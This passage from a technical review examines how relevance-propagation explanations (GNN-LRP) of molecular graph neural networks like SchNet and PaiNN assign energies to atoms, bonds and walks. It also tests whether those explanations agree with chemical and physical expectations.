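| All three | H, O, H (two different hydrogens) | 6 |

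There are three pairs of atoms, and each has $2^3 - 2 = 6$ walks that visit both of its atoms and no others. The score of an O–H bond is the sum of its six walk scores. The pair of hydrogen atoms is scored the same way, although they have no bond between them. SchNet links atoms based only on distance, so the user has to decide which pairs count as bonds.

Schnake and colleagues also define a score for a group $\mathcal{S}$ that includes every walk that stays inside it:

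$$R_{\mathcal{S}} = \sum_{\mathcal{W} \subseteq \mathcal{S}} R_{\mathcal{W}}$$

For a pair of atoms, this includes the walks that stay on either one. Subtracting them leaves the score for the pair alone:

$$R_{ij}^{\text{pair}} = R_{\{i,j\}} - R_{\{i\}} - R_{\{j\}}$$

In the example, this is 11.25 − 4 − 1 = 6.25 eV.

Someone who wants scores only for atoms still has to divide these 6.25 eV. There are at least three ways to do so:

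| Who gets a walk's score | Oxygen | Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| The last atom (the network's own division) | 6 | 5.25 |
| The first atom (ordinary LRP) | 9 | 2.25 |
| All atoms visited, in equal shares | 7.125 | 4.125 |

The last row is the Shapley value if we take $R_{\mathcal{S}}$ as the output for a group of atoms. All three rows add up to 11.25 eV and come from the same eight walks, so the differences between them don't reflect any property of the molecule. We can avoid choosing between the rows by leaving the 6.25 eV assigned to the pair.

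A pair's score is not the energy that the two atoms would have by themselves, because a real network is nonlinear and a third atom can change how the first two affect each other. Esders and colleagues point out that even a network with one layer, whose walks visit at most two atoms, does not compute a sum of separate pair energies, because each atom processes all its incoming messages together.

### Avoiding the growth in the number of walks

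If every atom is linked to every atom, a molecule with $N$ atoms has $N^{T+1}$ walks in a network with $T$ layers. The largest molecules in QM9 have 29 atoms, so a three-layer network gives $29^4 = 707{,}281$ walks. In its simplest form, GNN-LRP needs a separate pass through the network for each walk.

Schnake and colleagues reduced the number of walks by training a SchNet with a short cutoff of 2.5 Å. If this cutoff left each atom with eight links, including one to itself, the 29 atoms would have $29 \times 8^3 = 14{,}848$ three-step walks. The network still had an average error of only 0.015 eV on QM9. But three steps of 2.5 Å cover at most 7.5 Å, so two atoms further apart than that can't appear in the same walk, regardless of the chemistry.

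Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, found a way to calculate the score of a group without listing its walks. It uses the fact that

$$ac + ad + bc + bd = (a + b)(c + d)$$

The left-hand side has four products and the right-hand side only one. The score of a walk is also a product with one factor per layer (a matrix, in a real network), so one can add up the factors layer by layer instead of multiplying out every walk:

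$$R_j = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{S}} \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k \qquad \text{for } j \in \mathcal{S}$$

This is ordinary LRP, except that it discards relevance that leaves the group. The denominator still includes the atoms outside the group, so their share doesn't go to the atoms inside. When the group is hydrogen alone, the 5.25 eV in the example becomes 3 eV after the first step back and 1 eV after the second, which is the score of HHH.

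For a group of $|\mathcal{S}|$ atoms and $L$ layers, the computing time grows as $L|\mathcal{S}|^2$ instead of $|\mathcal{S}|^L$. Xiong and colleagues measured both methods on groups of five nodes, on an ordinary processor:

| Data | Layers | Summing over walks | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs | 3 | 0.22 s | 0.004 s |
| Artificial graphs | 5 | 6.1 s | 0.006 s |
| Artificial graphs | 7 | 142 s | 0.010 s |
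| Molecules (MUTAG) | 3 | 4.2 s | 0.029 s |
| Sentences | 3 | 316 s | 0.030 s |

On the artificial graphs, going from three to seven layers made the old method about 630 times slower, close to the factor of $5^4 = 625$ expected from the number of walks. The same change little more than doubled the new method's running time. On a fifth dataset, of online discussions, the old method ran out of memory or time, while the new one took 0.2 seconds.

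All these networks were classifiers, but the saving doesn't depend on the type of output. For the 29-atom molecule, scoring every atom and pair takes 435 passes, one for each of the 29 atoms and 406 pairs. Scoring every group of three would take another 3,654.

For users who only want the most important walks, *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) gives algorithms that find them in time that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of layers. The search is exact for routes through individual neurons but only approximate for walks through atoms. An atom-level walk's score is the sum of the scores of many neuron routes, and the walk with the highest sum may not contain the highest-scoring route. For example, a walk with two routes scoring 3 and 3 totals 6, while a walk with routes scoring 5 and −4 totals only 1.

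*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) reports an exact algorithm for finding the single most relevant atom-level walk, but the algorithm works only for networks without skip connections. A skip connection adds an atom's numbers from before a layer to those the layer computes. SchNet has one in every interaction block.

This kind of search suits a classifier better than an energy model. The top ten walks may explain why a network classifies a molecule as toxic, but they can leave out most of the energy if it is spread over thousands of small scores.

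### The propagation rule

Schnake and colleagues used LRP-γ, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, for most of their networks. Without that extra weight, several regions of an artificial graph received excessively positive or negative scores, and the noise was worse in larger and deeper networks.

Schnake and colleagues explain that SchNet lacks the alternating linear and ReLU layers that LRP-γ requires, so they had to use the basic rule, which is equivalent to gradient × input. The energy explanations therefore lack the protection against noise that was one of the main reasons for using LRP. SchNet has only three interaction blocks, which probably limits the noise. It also has biases, so part of the energy may go unassigned.

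Even where LRP-γ is available, it isn't automatically better for energies, because it shrinks opposing effects such as repulsion. The positive-only rule hides these effects altogether. If two atoms contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2, LRP-γ with γ = 1 assigns them 2.4 and −0.4.

### Walks that return to the same atom

SchNet's atoms send no messages to themselves, but the skip connections act like a link from each atom to itself, so many walks stay on one atom for a layer or more. Schnake and colleagues found that walks that stay on a single atom or use a single link dominated the explanation of paracetamol's energy.

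Pooling walks by the atoms they visit ignores whether a walk stays on an atom for a step. With three layers, 36 walks visit exactly three given atoms. Half include such a step, as in $i, i, j, k$, and the other half move at every step, as in $i, j, k, i$.

Bonneau and colleagues separated the two kinds of walk in a model of liquid water that represents each molecule by a single particle. The model predicts an effective energy, so a negative score means a stabilising effect, unlike with atomization energies. The three-particle walks that moved at every step were stabilising and favoured angles of about 50 to 60 degrees. Those with a pause were mostly destabilising and depended more on distance than on angle. The researchers suggest that these walks correct for pair interactions that would otherwise give the liquid too much structure.

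Two different network architectures gave this result, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one network. Pooling all 36 walks would have partly cancelled the opposing effects and made three-particle interactions look weaker than they were. However, the separate scores depend on how the network uses its layers as well as on the groups of particles.

### Who gets the credit for a shared walk?

The pair scores so far include only walks confined to the pair, which Esders and colleagues call the exclusive approach. Their inclusive approach counts every walk that visits both atoms, even if it also visits others. They prefer the inclusive approach for measuring how strongly two atoms interact, because the surrounding atoms are part of that interaction.

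For water and a model with two layers, each pair of atoms has 6 exclusive walks and 12 inclusive ones. The inclusive counts for the three pairs add up to 36, although only 24 walks visit more than one atom, because each of the six walks through all three atoms is counted three times. Inclusive scores therefore can't be used as bond energies that add up to a total.

Esders and colleagues also replace each walk's score with its absolute value and divide by the sum of all absolute values. Two walks with scores of 2 and −2 eV then count as a strong interaction, even though their energies add up to zero. This makes sense for a measure of influence, but the result has no unit. The fast method for groups also can't calculate it exactly, because taking the absolute values requires each walk's individual score.

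Xiong and colleagues offer a compromise between the two approaches. They multiply a walk's score by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each position outside the group, and ignore walks that never enter it. With $\alpha = 0$, only walks that stay entirely inside the group count. When nodes of a graph were ranked by importance, values near 0 worked best on artificial graphs with random surroundings, but larger values sometimes did better on molecules and sentences. For any $\alpha$ above 0, the scores of different groups overlap again.

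One could instead divide an energy completely among pairs by splitting each walk's score equally among all the pairs of atoms it visits. For a walk in water from one hydrogen atom through the oxygen atom to the other hydrogen, a third of the score would then go to the pair of hydrogens, although they have no bond and the walk never goes directly between them. If the score were divided between the two links the walk uses, all of it would go to the O–H bonds. Both methods give the same total energy but different bond energies.

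## Do explanations of atomization energies agree with what chemists know about bonds?

Chemists would expect an explanation of an atomization energy to assign most of the energy to bonds, and to assign more to bonds of higher order than to single bonds. Letzgus and colleagues tested explanations of SchNet against both expectations. Agreement would make the explanations plausible, but they might still not be faithful to the model.

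### Mapping a molecule with a probe atom

Earlier explanations of networks like SchNet scored atoms and points in space, not bonds. Sensitivity analysis of the atoms' positions was unsuitable because it gives the forces on the atoms, which are zero in a relaxed molecule. It would therefore suggest that the positions don't matter, a conclusion that *Quantum-chemical insights from interpretable atomistic neural networks* calls "clearly wrong".

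Schütt, Arbabzadah and colleagues (2016), in *Quantum-Chemical Insights from Deep Tensor Neural Networks*, used a probe atom instead. Their network, DTNN, was a predecessor of SchNet and also updates a list of numbers for each atom several times. To map a molecule, they placed an extra atom at a position $\mathbf{r}$ and let it receive messages from the molecule's atoms without sending any back:

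$$x_p^{(t+1)} = x_p^{(t)} + \sum_j v^{(t)}\bigl(x_j^{(t)}, |\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{r}_j|\bigr), \qquad \Omega(\mathbf{r}) = f_{\text{out}}\bigl(x_p^{(T)}\bigr)$$

Here $x_p$ is the probe's list of numbers, $v$ is the message from atom $j$ at position $\mathbf{r}_j$, and $f_{\text{out}}$ stands for the final layers, which convert the probe's list into an energy $\Omega$. Moving the probe around the molecule produces a map. The messages go only one way because a full extra atom would disturb the molecule and create a structure unlike any in the training data.

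DTNN was trained only on the total energies of molecules, but its maps distinguished single from multiple bonds and showed different degrees of aromaticity. Above an aromatic ring, the maps for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen probes differed from each other, as a chemist would expect. In their later work on SchNet, Schütt and colleagues compared the two networks' maps and called their overall appearance "remarkably robust" to the choice of network.

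However, a real atom also affects the molecule that acts on it, so $\Omega$ is not the molecule's actual potential. Schütt and his co-authors present it as a tool for visualising what the network has learned and leave open how it relates to standard quantities such as the electron density. A chemist can judge whether a map of $\Omega$ looks reasonable but has no measured value to compare it with.

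### Energies of single atoms

DTNN, like SchNet, predicts an energy for each atom and adds them up. Schütt and colleagues ranked aromatic rings by the total energy of their six carbon atoms, a measure of ring stability that the training data don't contain. A molecule with the formula C₆H₆O₃ came first, ahead of benzene and toluene. They found this remarkable because the molecule had also looked more aromatic than the other two in the probe maps. But the maps and the ranking come from the same kind of network with the same training, so they are weak evidence for each other.

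Schütt and colleagues acknowledge that a molecule's energy has no unique division among its atoms. In an ordinary organic molecule, each hydrogen atom is bonded to exactly one other atom. If a network moved 1 eV from every hydrogen atom to this neighbour, its predicted total energies would stay the same, but rings with more hydrogen atoms attached would rise in the ranking. The researchers respond that their network learns a single rule from a large dataset, whereas traditional quantum-chemical methods divide each molecule according to its own electron density. A single rule does make atoms from different molecules easier to compare, but another network may learn a different rule.

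*Quantum-chemical insights from interpretable atomistic neural networks* compares SchNet with a Behler–Parrinello network, which describes each atom's surroundings with hand-designed functions of distances and angles. With 100,000 training molecules from QM9, SchNet had an average error of 0.35 kcal/mol and the other network 0.77 kcal/mol. Both errors are within chemical accuracy, but the networks divided the energy among the atoms differently. SchNet gave atoms of the same element very similar energies, while the other network's energies varied more and formed separate peaks for carbon atoms in different surroundings.

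The networks also ranked aromatic rings differently. SchNet's most stable ring shares a side with a five-membered ring that contains oxygen, and six of its top ten rings have a group with a carbon–carbon triple bond. The researchers explain that these neighbours extend the ring's electron system. The other network gave higher ranks to rings with OH or NH₂ groups, which the researchers explain by saying that these groups donate electrons to the ring. They find it particularly remarkable that the rankings are chemically plausible, but if chemistry can explain two different rankings, plausibility does little to show that either is correct. Even SchNet and the closely related DTNN rank different molecules first.

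The two networks agreed much better when they learned dipole moments, which measure the separation of positive and negative charge in a molecule. For this task, each network predicts a charge $q_i$ for every atom and combines the charges with the atoms' positions:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu} = \sum_i q_i \mathbf{r}_i$$

Moving charge from one atom to another usually changes this sum, so the training data constrain how charge is divided more tightly than how energy is divided. Agreement between networks therefore depends partly on how tightly the predicted property constrains its parts.

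### Bond scores from walks

Unlike probe maps and atom energies, GNN-LRP can test expectations about bonds directly. It scores walks, and the walks that visit two bonded atoms give a score for their bond. Schnake and colleagues applied it to a SchNet trained on 110,000 QM9 molecules. They took the atomization energy as positive for a stable molecule, centred it by subtracting an average, and explained the result.

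In paracetamol, the aromatic ring bonds and other higher-order bonds contributed strongly to the predicted energy, while regions with single bonds contributed negatively. The explained quantity is a difference from an average, so a negative score can mean that a region holds less energy than is typical. It doesn't mean that a single bond pushes atoms apart.

Paracetamol has 11 heavy atoms, two more than the largest molecules in QM9. SchNet accepts molecules of any size, but its average error on QM9 doesn't show how accurate it is for paracetamol. The second test by Schnake and colleagues, on 1,000 random QM9 molecules, therefore provides better evidence. The average score of a bond increased with its order, although SchNet receives only elements and distances as input.

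These averages combine bonds between different elements, and only the average for single bonds includes bonds to hydrogen, because hydrogen forms only single bonds. If bonds to hydrogen had low scores for any reason, they would lower that average. This can't explain why triple bonds score higher than double bonds, but comparing single, double and triple bonds between carbon atoms alone would have been a cleaner test.

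Schnake and colleagues also explained dipole moments, which the network predicted with an average error of 0.039 debye. GNN-LRP could not explain the length of the dipole vector directly, because calculating the length is a nonlinear step, so they held the direction of the predicted dipole fixed and explained the part of the vector in that direction. In paracetamol, the scores changed gradually from one side of the molecule to the other, matching its positive and negative poles. Walks over one link showed the poles most clearly, while walks over three links appeared to weaken them. The scores also matched the poles on average across 1,000 molecules, after a correction for the number of atoms in each region.

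This result agrees with chemistry, but the dipole formula alone makes part of it likely. The formula multiplies each atom's charge by its position relative to a reference point, typically the centre of mass. If two atoms have equal charges, the one twice as far from the centre along the dipole contributes twice as much. High scores near the ends of a molecule therefore come partly from this formula, which is the last step of the calculation, rather than from anything the network had to learn.

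### Comparing molecules with single-bonded ones

Letzgus and colleagues tested how the reference value affects the agreement with chemistry. They first trained a SchNet with a reference value of zero, so that its explanations cover the whole atomization energy. For a second network, they set the reference from the mean energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds and retrained SchNet to predict the difference from this reference, as described earlier. The second network's mean absolute error was 0.015 eV, slightly below the first network's 0.017 eV.

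A small example with invented numbers shows the purpose of this reference. Suppose that molecules with only single bonds have 4 eV of atomization energy per atom, and that a molecule with ten atoms and one double bond has 43 eV. With a reference of zero, the explanation has to distribute 43 eV. With the single-bond reference, it has to distribute only

$$43 - 10 \times 4 = 3 \text{ eV}$$

The molecule differs by these 3 eV from a typical single-bonded molecule of the same size, so one would expect to find them at the double bond. Letzgus and colleagues also expected the scores of single atoms to be close to zero on average.

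For paracetamol, the first network's heat map gave much of the energy to atoms, and the strengths of different bonds were hard to distinguish. In the retrained network's map, the aromatic ring and the double bond stood out. Together with the earlier study, this gives three explanations of the same molecule:

| Reference value | Aromatic and double bonds | Single bonds |
|---|---|---|
| An average (Schnake and colleagues) | Strongly positive | Negative |
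| Zero | Hard to distinguish from single bonds | Hard to distinguish from other bonds |
| Mean of single-bonded molecules, per atom | Large | Small |

Letzgus and colleagues then averaged the scores over 100 random QM9 molecules. In both networks, the average score of a bond increased with its order, as expected. Atoms, however, received the most energy in the first network and less in the second.

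The second expectation therefore holds with either reference value, but the first clearly fails with a reference of zero. Letzgus and colleagues say that both networks capture the physics of bond orders fairly well, but that the atoms' large scores make the first network's predictions hard to interpret.

The first network's explanation may still be faithful. Atoms of the same element form similar numbers of bonds in most QM9 molecules, so a network can estimate much of the energy by counting atoms. QM9 contains no separated atoms, so the network does not need to learn that a separated atom has an atomization energy of zero. The narrow range of SchNet's atom energies in the comparison with the Behler–Parrinello network is consistent with this. If the network does work this way, an explanation that assigned most of the energy to bonds would agree with what chemists know but misrepresent the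 network.

### Stretching a bond

One way to test an explanation is to lengthen a single bond and leave the rest of the molecule unchanged. A good explanation should then show the loss of atomization energy near that bond. Letzgus and colleagues lengthened the bond between carbon and oxygen in a QM9 molecule, H₇C₅N₃O, by 0.4 Å. The first network predicted that the atomization energy would decrease by 1.45 eV, and the retrained network predicted a decrease of 2.46 eV.

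The scores of atoms and bonds in the stretched region fell sharply in the retrained network's heat map, and some became negative. The first network's map barely changed. Letzgus and colleagues conclude that a suitable reference value helps identify the parts of a molecule that make it more or less stable.

The colour scale could account for much of this contrast. The molecule has 16 atoms and at least 15 bonds. At roughly 4 eV per bond, its atomization energy is about 60 eV, so a decrease of 1.45 eV is only 2 or 3 per cent of the energy that the first map displays. If the scores around the bond add up to 12 eV in the first network and 1 eV in the second, and the entire decrease falls there, the first total drops by 12 per cent to 10.55 eV, while the second drops to −0.45 eV and changes sign. A viewer could miss the first change but would easily notice the second.

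Letzgus and colleagues raised the scores to the power of 0.7 when drawing the maps, to make the bonds more visible. This makes small changes even harder to see. If we apply it to the total of 12 eV in the example, the visible decrease shrinks from 12 to 9 per cent.

One could avoid the problem by subtracting each network's scores for the relaxed molecule from its scores for the stretched one. If the scores satisfy conservation, these differences add up to the predicted change, −1.45 eV for the first network, whatever the size of the original scores. A map of the differences could show whether the first network's scores also locate the change at the stretched bond. Letzgus and colleagues do not show such a map, so their test doesn't establish that finding the bond requires the reference value.

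### Two networks, two functions

The two predicted changes also reveal a problem with retraining. Stretching a bond doesn't add or remove atoms, so the reference value $\tilde{y}$ is the same for both shapes and should cancel:

$$\bigl[f(x_{\text{stretched}}) - \tilde{y}\bigr] - \bigl[f(x_{\text{relaxed}}) - \tilde{y}\bigr] = f(x_{\text{stretched}}) - f(x_{\text{relaxed}})$$

If the retrained network had computed exactly $f - \tilde{y}$, it would therefore also have predicted a decrease of 1.45 eV. Its actual prediction is larger by 1.01 eV, about 60 times the average error of either network on QM9.

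For relaxed molecules, the networks' predictions must be much closer. If one network has an average error of 0.017 eV and the other 0.015 eV on the same molecules, their predictions, with the reference value added back, can differ by at most 0.032 eV on average. But QM9 has no stretched bonds, so accuracy on it doesn't show how well either network predicts the energy of a molecule with a stretched bond.

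Letzgus and colleagues emphasise that both networks predict a decrease in atomization energy for the stretched molecule, as well-trained networks should. The decrease is correct, but predicting it is an easy test because almost any distortion of a relaxed molecule lowers its atomization energy. They give no quantum-chemical value for the stretched molecule, so readers can't tell which prediction is more accurate, and the one with the clearer heat map could be the less accurate of the two.

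The larger decrease also makes the change in the second map easier to see. The comparison therefore mixes at least three effects: a new reference value, a new function and a different amount of energy to explain. Retraining the first network with its reference value still at zero would have helped to separate them, because any change in the explanation would then have come from training alone. *Quantum-chemical insights from interpretable atomistic neural networks* reports that SchNet networks trained on different parts of QM9 give similar atom energies. This makes large random differences less likely, but the finding concerns the networks' own atom energies, not scores for walks or bonds.

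### Agreement that the reference builds in

Letzgus and colleagues chose the single-bond reference partly to bring the scores of atoms close to zero. Lower atom scores in the second network therefore suggest that the method worked as intended, but are only weak evidence that the network has learned about bonds. In the invented example, suppose that the explanation of the 43 eV gives 4 eV to each of the ten atoms and 3 eV to the double bond. Subtracting 4 eV per atom leaves nothing on the atoms and 3 eV on the bond. The bond's share of the energy rises from 7 to 100 per cent, although the explanation contains no new information about the bond.

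The reference also changes the meaning of the first expectation. Of the 20 bonds in paracetamol, 13 are single bonds, and the retrained network's map gives them little relevance. Yet single bonds take a lot of energy to break, for example 4.4 eV for a carbon–hydrogen bond in ethane. The map leaves this energy out because it compares paracetamol with single-bonded molecules. It can show which bonds make paracetamol more stable than a single-bonded molecule of the same size, but it can't confirm that bonds hold most of the full atomization energy. A reference of zero could confirm this, but with that reference the atoms received the most relevance.

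The order of the bond scores is better evidence than the size of the atoms' scores. Letzgus and colleagues found this order with both reference values, and Schnake and colleagues found it with a third. The choice of reference value doesn't force triple bonds to score higher than double bonds, so the result could have been different.

The comparison still tests only the order of the bond scores, not their size, because both studies report average scores in arbitrary units. This is surprising from Letzgus and colleagues, who emphasize units. With scores in electronvolts, a chemist could see whether the network assigns a double bond slightly more energy than a single bond or several times as much.

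### A reference for each question

Letzgus and colleagues hold that the reference value depends on the user's question, for molecules as for prices and ages. A chemist who wants to know why a molecule takes so much energy to pull apart needs a reference of zero, while one who wants to know why it takes more energy than similar molecules with only single bonds needs the second reference. The two heat maps of paracetamol don't contradict each other, because each explains the energy relative to a different reference.

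This is a good answer to the objection that the single-bond reference is arbitrary. Chemists often compare a molecule with a simpler relative, and a map that highlights the aromatic ring and the double bond is more useful for this than one in which all bonds look alike. For relaxed molecules like those in QM9, the retrained network's predictions are also close enough to the original ones that the network is a reasonable substitute, provided it computes them in a similar way.

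The defence is weaker when Letzgus and colleagues say that a well-chosen reference allows better validation of the model. A user who picks the reference that makes the map agree with chemistry can't count the agreement as a success of the network. To avoid this, the user could choose several references in advance and predict how the scores should change from one to another. For example, single bonds should score close to zero relative to single-bonded molecules and below zero relative to molecules with many double bonds. Schnake and colleagues found negative scores for regions with single bonds, relative to an average that included molecules with multiple bonds. These scores fit the pattern, but they come from a different network, and nobody made the prediction beforehand.

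## Do learned interactions between atoms obey known physical rules?

Bond order concerns neighbouring atoms in relaxed molecules. A machine-learned potential must also describe atoms that share no bond and molecules far from their relaxed shape, because it is mainly used for molecular dynamics. These simulations calculate the forces on all atoms, move each atom a tiny step and repeat this millions of times.

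Esders and colleagues used relevance scores to test whether potentials learn four general rules:

1. The strength of an interaction depends on the elements involved and on the predicted property.
2. Properties that are not sums over the parts of a molecule involve longer distances.
3. Interactions weaken with distance according to a power law.
4. Two pairs of atoms at the same distance can interact differently, depending on the atoms around them.

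They compared SchNet with PaiNN, a later message-passing network. SchNet represents each atom with a list of scalars. PaiNN adds vectors that rotate with the molecule, so the messages between atoms can include information about directions as well as distances.

### Three measures

Esders and colleagues base all the measures on the normalised absolute walk scores described earlier, which they call importance:

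$$P(\mathcal{W}) = \frac{|R_{\mathcal{W}}|}{\sum_{\mathcal{W}'} |R_{\mathcal{W}'}|}$$

The interaction strength of atoms $i$ and $j$ is the total importance of the walks that visit both:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{\mathcal{W}:\, i,j \in \mathcal{W}} P(\mathcal{W})$$

In the earlier example with one oxygen and one hydrogen atom, walks through both atoms accounted for 6.25 of the 11.25 eV, so the strength is 0.56.

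The interaction range shows how far apart atoms can be and still matter to the prediction. The length $d(\mathcal{W})$ of a walk is the largest distance between any two of its atoms. The range is the length of the longest walk that has at least a thousandth of the importance of the most important one:

$$\lambda = \max \bigl\{ d(\mathcal{W}) : P(\mathcal{W}) \ge 0.001 \, P_{\max} \bigr\}$$

Without the threshold, the range would only measure how far the network can reach. But the threshold also excludes long walks that are individually weak but important together. A second measure, $\bigl(\sum_{\mathcal{W}} P(\mathcal{W})\, d(\mathcal{W})^4\bigr)^{1/4}$, includes every walk and gives more weight to long ones. Both measures lead to the same conclusions.

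For the fourth rule, Esders and colleagues sort pairs of atoms by distance and compare the strongest pair at distance $R$ with a weak one, at the 10th percentile:

$$\gamma(R) = \log_{10} \frac{s_{\text{strongest}}(R)}{s_{\text{10th percentile}}(R)}$$

They call this quantity, $\gamma$, many-bodyness. A value of 1 means the strengths differ by a factor of 10. If the energy of a pair depended only on its elements and distance, all pairs of the same elements at the same distance would have the same strength. But the formula doesn't separate pairs by element, so a difference between carbon–carbon and carbon–hydrogen pairs also raises $\gamma$, even if the surrounding atoms have no effect.

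### Nitrogen in two networks

To test the first two rules, Esders and colleagues trained SchNet and PaiNN, each with three layers, on four properties from QM9. In both networks, interaction strengths vary with the elements and the property, as the first rule requires. But among atoms less than 1.6 Å apart, which are mostly bonded, nitrogen–nitrogen pairs have the strongest interaction in SchNet's energy predictions and the weakest in PaiNN's.

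Esders and colleagues can't say which network is closer to the truth because they have no correct ranking to compare with, although they assume one exists. Textbook bond strengths can't serve as that ranking, because the measure has no sign and includes walks through neighbouring atoms.

The disagreement limits what a chemist can learn from either network. Someone who had trained only SchNet might have taken its ranking as a discovery about nitrogen. The two networks may divide the energy differently, or GNN-LRP may represent one of them less faithfully, and the comparison doesn't show which. It does show that the first rule is weak, since a network can satisfy it with almost any ranking of the elements.

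The patterns agree better for atoms more than 1.6 Å apart, although nitrogen–nitrogen pairs are still weak in PaiNN's energy predictions but strongest in the other seven cases. At these distances, the strengths mostly reflect how far apart the elements typically are. Both networks receive the same molecules, so some agreement is expected.

### Longer range for properties of the whole molecule

Atomization energy is an extensive property, which means that one can estimate it by adding up contributions from the parts of a molecule. An intensive property depends on the molecule as a whole. Examples are the energies of the highest occupied and the lowest unoccupied orbital (HOMO and LUMO), which describe the most loosely held electrons and the first free place for an extra one. The ranges in ångströms were:

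| Property | SchNet | PaiNN |
|---|---|---|
| Atomization energy | 4.14 | 3.88 |
| Dipole moment | 6.34 | 4.18 |
| HOMO energy | 7.04 | 6.97 |
| LUMO energy | 7.01 | 6.96 |

The orbital energies clearly support the second rule. Two different networks learned interactions with nearly the same range for these energies, about 3 Å longer than for the atomization energy, even though neither network was given information about which properties are intensive.

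The dipole moment is harder to interpret. In the preprint, Esders and colleagues wrote that SchNet "correctly treats it as an intensive property" and suggested that PaiNN might build the dipole from local charges and dipoles. In the journal version, they still class the dipole moment as intensive but add that a network could treat it as extensive, because the network only has to predict a local charge for each atom. The numbers are the same in both versions. If long-range and short-range interactions are both reasonable, the dipole moment can't be used to test the rule.

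### Decay with distance

For the other two rules, Esders and colleagues used Ac-Ala3-NHMe, a short chain of amino acids with 42 atoms that can fold and unfold. They took about 85,000 snapshots from the MD22 dataset and used most of them to train five versions of PaiNN and the rest to check them. The versions have one to five layers, with cutoffs of 15, 7.5, 5, 3.75 and 3 Å respectively. The number of layers times the cutoff is always 15 Å, more than the length of the molecule, so information can in principle travel between any two atoms.

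Forces between distant atoms typically follow power laws. The force falls as $r^{-2}$ between two charges, as $r^{-4}$ between two permanent dipoles, and as $r^{-7}$ for the weak attraction called London dispersion. The energy of London dispersion falls as $r^{-6}$, so doubling the distance always divides it by 64. An exponential decay instead divides the value by the same factor with each additional ångström, and at long enough distances it falls below any power law.

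The interaction strength did not follow a power law in any of the five networks. In the one-layer network, it levelled off at about 5 Å. In the other four, an exponential curve fitted better than a power law, and the decay became faster with each added layer.

Esders and colleagues trace the exponential decay to the number of walks. Let $c$ be the cutoff, $L$ the number of layers and $n$ the average number of atoms within the cutoff. The number of walks that connect two atoms at distance $d$ is then approximately

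$$N(d) = \begin{cases} n^L & \text{if } d \le c \\ n^{L - d/c} & \text{if } c < d \le Lc \\ 0 & \text{if } d > Lc \end{cases}$$

A walk between distant atoms needs some of its steps to cover the distance, leaving fewer for detours, so each additional cutoff length divides the number of walks by $n$. The formula gives the following numbers for three layers, a cutoff of 5 Å and 20 neighbours. The last column shows a power law, scaled to 1 at 15 Å.

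| Distance | Number of walks | $r^{-6}$, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 Å | 89 | 64 |
| 10 Å | 20 | 11 |
| 12.5 Å | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 15 Å | 1 | 1 |
| 20 Å | 0 | 0.18 |

The two columns differ only slightly up to 15 Å and most clearly beyond that, where the network can't connect the atoms.

The number of walks convincingly explains why distant atoms have little influence, but the explanation is incomplete. At a fixed density of atoms, a shorter cutoff also means fewer neighbours. In the example, the number of walks would fall by a factor of 1.75 per ångström for the two-layer network, 1.82 for three layers, 1.77 for four and 1.63 for five. This doesn't match the observed decay, which gets faster with each added layer. The average score of a walk must therefore also change with distance, and it could in principle compensate for the falling number of walks if training made long walks important enough.

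Interaction strength also differs from physical force, although Esders and colleagues say that a power law in the strengths would directly imply one in the energies and forces. The strength of a pair is a share of absolute relevance, and it includes walks through all the atoms in between. A potential with exactly the right dispersion force could therefore have strengths that decay differently, so the violated rule is evidence of a limitation rather than a measured error in the forces.

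### Removing the cutoff

If the architecture forces the decay, a network without that constraint might learn the correct decay. Esders and colleagues tested this with two three-layer PaiNNs. Both had a cutoff of 15 Å, so every atom received messages from all the others in every layer. One kept the usual cutoff function, a cosine curve that smoothly reduces messages to zero at the cutoff, and the other had none.

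With the cosine curve, the interaction strength fell steadily as distance increased. Without it, the strength fell at first and then rose again at longer distances, which makes no physical sense. Esders and colleagues conclude that the cosine curve, not learning, produced the steady decay, and that the networks don't learn the correct behaviour without such constraints.

This matters for the design of newer potentials. In *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) review potentials trained on large, varied datasets for use on many kinds of material. One of their six questions is whether such models can handle long-range interactions, and whether it matters. They describe transformers, whose attention can connect all atoms directly, as a more natural way to model long-range forces, but say they may need more training data.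 The experiment without a cosine curve supports this caution, since a network that could use long distances freely used them badly. Creed and colleagues also expect many systems to need a separate, explicit treatment of long-range interactions.

### The effect of surrounding atoms

All five networks gave different strengths to pairs at the same distance, as the fourth rule requires. With three or more layers, many-bodyness increased with distance. In the five-layer network, it exceeded 4 at distances below 8 Å, so the strongest pairs were more than 10,000 times as strong as the weak ones. Esders and colleagues suspect this is unphysical.

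The number of available routes may explain part of it. With a cutoff of 3 Å, information needs at least three steps to pass between two atoms almost 8 Å apart. Many routes exist if other atoms fill the space between them, but if that space is mostly empty, the information may have to take a longer route along the chain.

In the preprint's appendix, Esders and colleagues also give values for untrained networks, with random weights:

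| Layers | Range, untrained | Range, trained | Many-bodyness, untrained | Many-bodyness, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.55 Å | 8.55 Å | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 4.68 Å | 5.57 Å | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2.60 Å | 4.03 Å | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.94 Å | 2.92 Å | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.63 Å | 2.57 Å | 2.30 | 1.70 |

Many-bodyness here is an average over all distances. The three-layer network had almost the same value before and after training, and the four- and five-layer networks had higher values with random weights than after training. Much of the effect therefore comes from the architecture. Agreement with the fourth rule is weak evidence that a network has learned how surrounding atoms matter, because an untrained network also agrees with it.

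The interaction range is better evidence of learning. Training increased it in every network with more than one layer. In the one-layer network, the range already covered the whole molecule, but the second measure rose from 3.69 to 4.41 Å. Most of the increase came late in training, when the error had almost stopped falling. Esders and colleagues suggest that a network first learns from each atom's immediate surroundings and needs the wider surroundings only to remove the last errors.

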